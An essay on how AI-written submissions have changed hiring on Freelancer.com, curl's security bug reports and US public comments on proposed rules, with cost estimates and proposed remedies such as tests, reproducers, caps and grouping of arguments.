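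Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, with the largest gains among people who had previously written generic letters. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that freelancers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so spending an hour tailoring a letter by hand improved a freelancer's chance of a callback less than it had before.

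Employers relied more on reputation instead, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. But Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, in job completion or in wages. The steady number of hires is consistent with the simulated 19%, since employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. The steady wages are evidence against the simulated 5% fall, at least in the short run. The tool wrote only 16.8% of the letters, and the data end five months after the launch, so the full effect may have been larger.

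*Labor market signals* (2026), from Tilburg University, reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. That preference is hard to act on because most readers can't tell which letters people wrote.

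### How curl's bug reports got better and the workload got worse

The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on perhaps 30 billion phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 its developers paid $500 to $10,000 to people who found security flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that about one submission in six used to be correct, but that by the start of 2026 only one in 20 or 30 was. One convincing report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain and included a faked debugging session. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wasted far too much time on it.

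Stenberg first tried milder remedies. When the submission form asked people whether they had used AI, they admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People Stenberg banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. Stenberg then announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January.

By late April the developers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports again, as in 2024, and made-up reports had almost disappeared (Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, calls this the "high quality chaos era"). Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and by May the rate was four to five times that of 2024. The table puts these figures together, starting from 100 reports in 2024:

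| | 2024 | 2025, at the lowest accuracy | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Share confirmed as security flaws | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Confirmed | 16 | 9 | 72 |
| Not confirmed | 84 | 216 | 378 |

The developers now reject more reports than they did when most were junk, even though the share they confirm has recovered. The rejected reports are also more useful than before. About 43% of all reports in 2026, or roughly 190 of the 450, described an ordinary bug.

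#### Why the reports improved

The improvement came soon after the rewards ended, but better models probably explain most of it. Four days after the change, Stenberg's early data suggested that it might not make much difference. Later in February, the flow of reports had fallen substantially (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*). But curl had also moved its reporting form to another website when it ended the rewards, which could have put people off. In March it moved back, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*), and the number of reports then rose above its old level.

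Reports to other projects improved at about the same time, which curl's decision about rewards can't explain. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, as saying that all open source projects now get good AI-made reports, where months earlier they got obviously wrong ones. Willison also quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux security, as saying that the Linux security list used to get two or three reports a week, then about ten a week as AI-written junk arrived. Since the start of 2026, Tarreau says, it has received five to ten a day, most of them correct.

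Projects can get a flood of bad reports without offering rewards. Someone in the audience at Stenberg's February talk said reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered money. Ending curl's rewards may still have deterred some people who were only guessing. To measure that effect, a project would have to bring rewards back while the models stayed the same.

#### Too many correct reports

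A correct report takes more work to handle than a false one. After confirming a flaw, the developers have to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an explanation. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* that they can't ignore real flaws just because AI found them, since that would leave users exposed. By late May they had 12 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release, and Stenberg (2026) described in *The pressure* a strain the project had never experienced.

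In July the team stopped accepting security reports. The maintainers rested and worked on new features, and they considered the pause one of their best decisions. Customers with paid support contracts still got help, but no other company bought a contract to get it. Nobody knows whether attackers found anything that month. Reports resumed in August. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release fixed 22 flaws, including a serious one.

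Since 26 October, the curl project has handled minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below the serious level. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The team hopes the change will spread the work among more people.

### Public comments and the temptation to count them

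When a US federal agency proposes a rule, the public can comment on it, usually through regulations.gov. Agencies don't have to verify who the commenters are, according to GAO (2019), the audit office of Congress. Cultural Heritage Partners' *Writing adverse comments* (2026) explains that an agency must respond to distinct arguments but doesn't have to give an argument more weight because many people made it.

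Journalists and politicians count comments, and until September 2026 one person could add almost a million to the total. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to its count of comments received. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tried this on a proposal about public land, using one form and no AI. The count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

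News outlets reported about 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The website counted 496,606, but the agency posted only 164,654. The website also counted 656,575 comments on a technical order about one Airbus model, but only four were posted. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found that the government removed the question from the form on 4 September, but that the old counts were still online in late October.

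A large gap between the number of comments an agency receives and the number it posts doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The Environmental Protection Agency sometimes posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains why it received 121,798 comments on one docket and posted 2,095. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, the two counts roughly matched for most rules.

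The number of public comments was growing long before language models could write them. Marcum and Paine (2026) found in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies published an average of 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few rules that drew huge organised campaigns account for much of the total. Fake comments also predate chatbots. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, public relations firms submitted comments in the names of invented and dead people. New York's attorney general later fined companies involved (Techdirt, *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies*, 2023).

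#### The campaign against a clean-air rule

In June 2025 the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area considered charging fees on new gas heaters, starting at $50 to $100 each. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for writing to officials. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of the campaign. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, and five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about the ones sent in their names. The agency's board rejected the proposal seven to five.

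Five replies are too few to show how many comments were fake. Even if those five people were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. About 100 replies from randomly chosen commenters would have given an estimate accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people, and a 4% response rate could have produced 20,000 genuine messages.

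People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rule, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The title's claim that the comments swayed the decision is plausible, but there isn't enough evidence to separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

Similar disputes have followed elsewhere. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a campaign against a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments against renewable energy, but that regulators there have done little about them.

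### Redesigning what people submit

Suppose the building firm wants a second accounts clerk. It used to get 100 applications, 20 of them from good candidates. Of these applicants, 16 good candidates and 16 weak ones sent tailored letters, so the manager interviewed only those people and needed about two interviews to find a good one. Now all the letters are tailored and another 100 weak candidates apply, so only one in ten applicants is good and the manager needs about ten interviews. At $60 of the manager's time per interview, the cost of finding a good candidate rises from $120 to $600.

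A test could replace the letter. Assume that 80% of good candidates and 20% of weak ones pass, and that software marks it at no cost. Of 200 candidates, 16 good ones and 36 weak ones would pass, and the manager would need an average of 3.25 interviews. The table values candidates' time at $30 an hour and each interview at an hour:

| Method | Cost to the firm | Cost to candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
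| Interview candidates at random | $600 | $300 | $900 |
| Give all 200 a one-hour test | $195 | $6,098 | $6,293 |
| Give 50, drawn by lot, a 15-minute test | $195 | $473 | $668 |

The one-hour test saves the firm about $400 but takes almost $6,000 worth of the candidates' time. Drawing lots to decide who takes the test avoids most of that waste and still leaves about a 99% chance that at least one good candidate passes. The saving assumes that a short test sorts candidates as well as a long one. If software can take the test for candidates, their results will sort them no better than their letters did.

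#### Automatic tests

A bug report can include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. A computer can run it without anyone reading the report, so this test would have exposed the invented flaw of May 2025 at once. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that Linux now requires a verified reproducer with AI-found bugs and wants the reports sent straight to the relevant developers. Torvalds, who founded Linux, sees little point in a private list because other people with similar tools will find the same bugs.

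A reproducer shows that something goes wrong, but not whether it matters. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in one email, with reproducers. The developers confirmed five as security flaws, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Many of the problems would arise only in combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use. The developers had already begun to raise their standard for calling a minor problem a security flaw, so they probably confirmed fewer than they once would have. They can't dismiss every minor problem, because another organisation could then register it as a security flaw.

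#### Caps

A limit on submissions makes people choose which ones to send. Freelancer.com lets free members bid on six jobs a month, so each bid uses up a chance to apply for another job, even if software writes the proposal. But members can pay $4.99 a month for 50 bids or $8.95 for 100, which is about ten cents per extra bid. Jobs still get an average of 51 bids each, so the limit doesn't keep competition low.

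Caps also hold back people who have many useful things to submit. In autumn 2025 a researcher sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems found with AI, which led the developers to make about 50 fixes. A limit of five reports a month would have spread that list over more than three years. An institution could allow more submissions from people whose earlier ones were useful. It also has to stop people from opening extra accounts, perhaps by asking for a personhood credential.

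#### Reputation

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation when cover letters became less useful, but reputation may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimated that ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in freelancers' ability. Reputation also favours people who already have work, whereas a beginner with no ratings could once compensate with a good letter. An employer could set aside some small jobs for newcomers and accept that more of those jobs will go badly.

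Most people who report a flaw to curl have never written to the project before, so curl's maintainers can't judge them by their record. Linux uses a reporter's experience mainly to decide who needs help. Tarreau (2026) proposed that experienced reporters write directly to the developers concerned, and that the central security team deal mainly with newcomers. This reduces the central team's mail without turning new people away.

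#### Lotteries

Drawing lots works for a vacancy because the firm needs only one good clerk and several candidates could do the job. However, the firm may miss the best candidate, and anyone who can enter twice has an advantage. Lots would work badly for security reports, because if curl's maintainers read a random half, they would miss about half of the flaws that only one person had reported.

If an agency receives 20,000 public comments on a proposed rule and reads a random 400, it can estimate the share opposed to within about five percentage points. But if only one comment points out a legal mistake, the agency has a 98% chance of missing it. Even counting every comment wouldn't measure public opinion, because commenters choose to take part. An agency that wants to know what residents think should survey a random sample of them.

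#### Weighing arguments

Federal agencies can already ignore the number of comments and consider each distinct argument once. A campaign then gains nothing by submitting the same argument 20,000 times, whether or not the writers are real. Software could group comments that make the same point in different words, so that staff read a few from each group and every comment that fits no group. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, is studying how to process comments. It sought consultants in April (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026) and asked for public views in October.

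In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) describes concerns that agencies' use of AI could make their decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that groups comments with software can reduce this risk by publishing the groups along with all the comments, so that people can check whether the software overlooked their argument.

One reader of Haddad and Marcum's July post, who had checked comments submitted in bulk between 2005 and 2020, suggested letting established organisations upload a single file for their supporters. That reader's audit had found that the inflated numbers did not come from legitimate organisations, which have reputations to protect. Without this option, an organisation may send its supporters to the website to comment individually, which takes up their time and makes unusual arguments harder to find. But limiting the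 option to registered organisations would exclude informal groups of neighbours.

Opponents can also produce many different arguments. Suppose a campaign generates 500 distinct objections to a rule for $15, or three cents each. If agency staff spend an hour on each at $60 an hour, the agency pays $30,000, and the rule may be months late even if every objection is honest. Agencies could answer minor objections in a sentence, much as curl now treats more of its minor flaws as ordinary bugs, but someone would still have to read each objection closely enough to tell whether it was minor.
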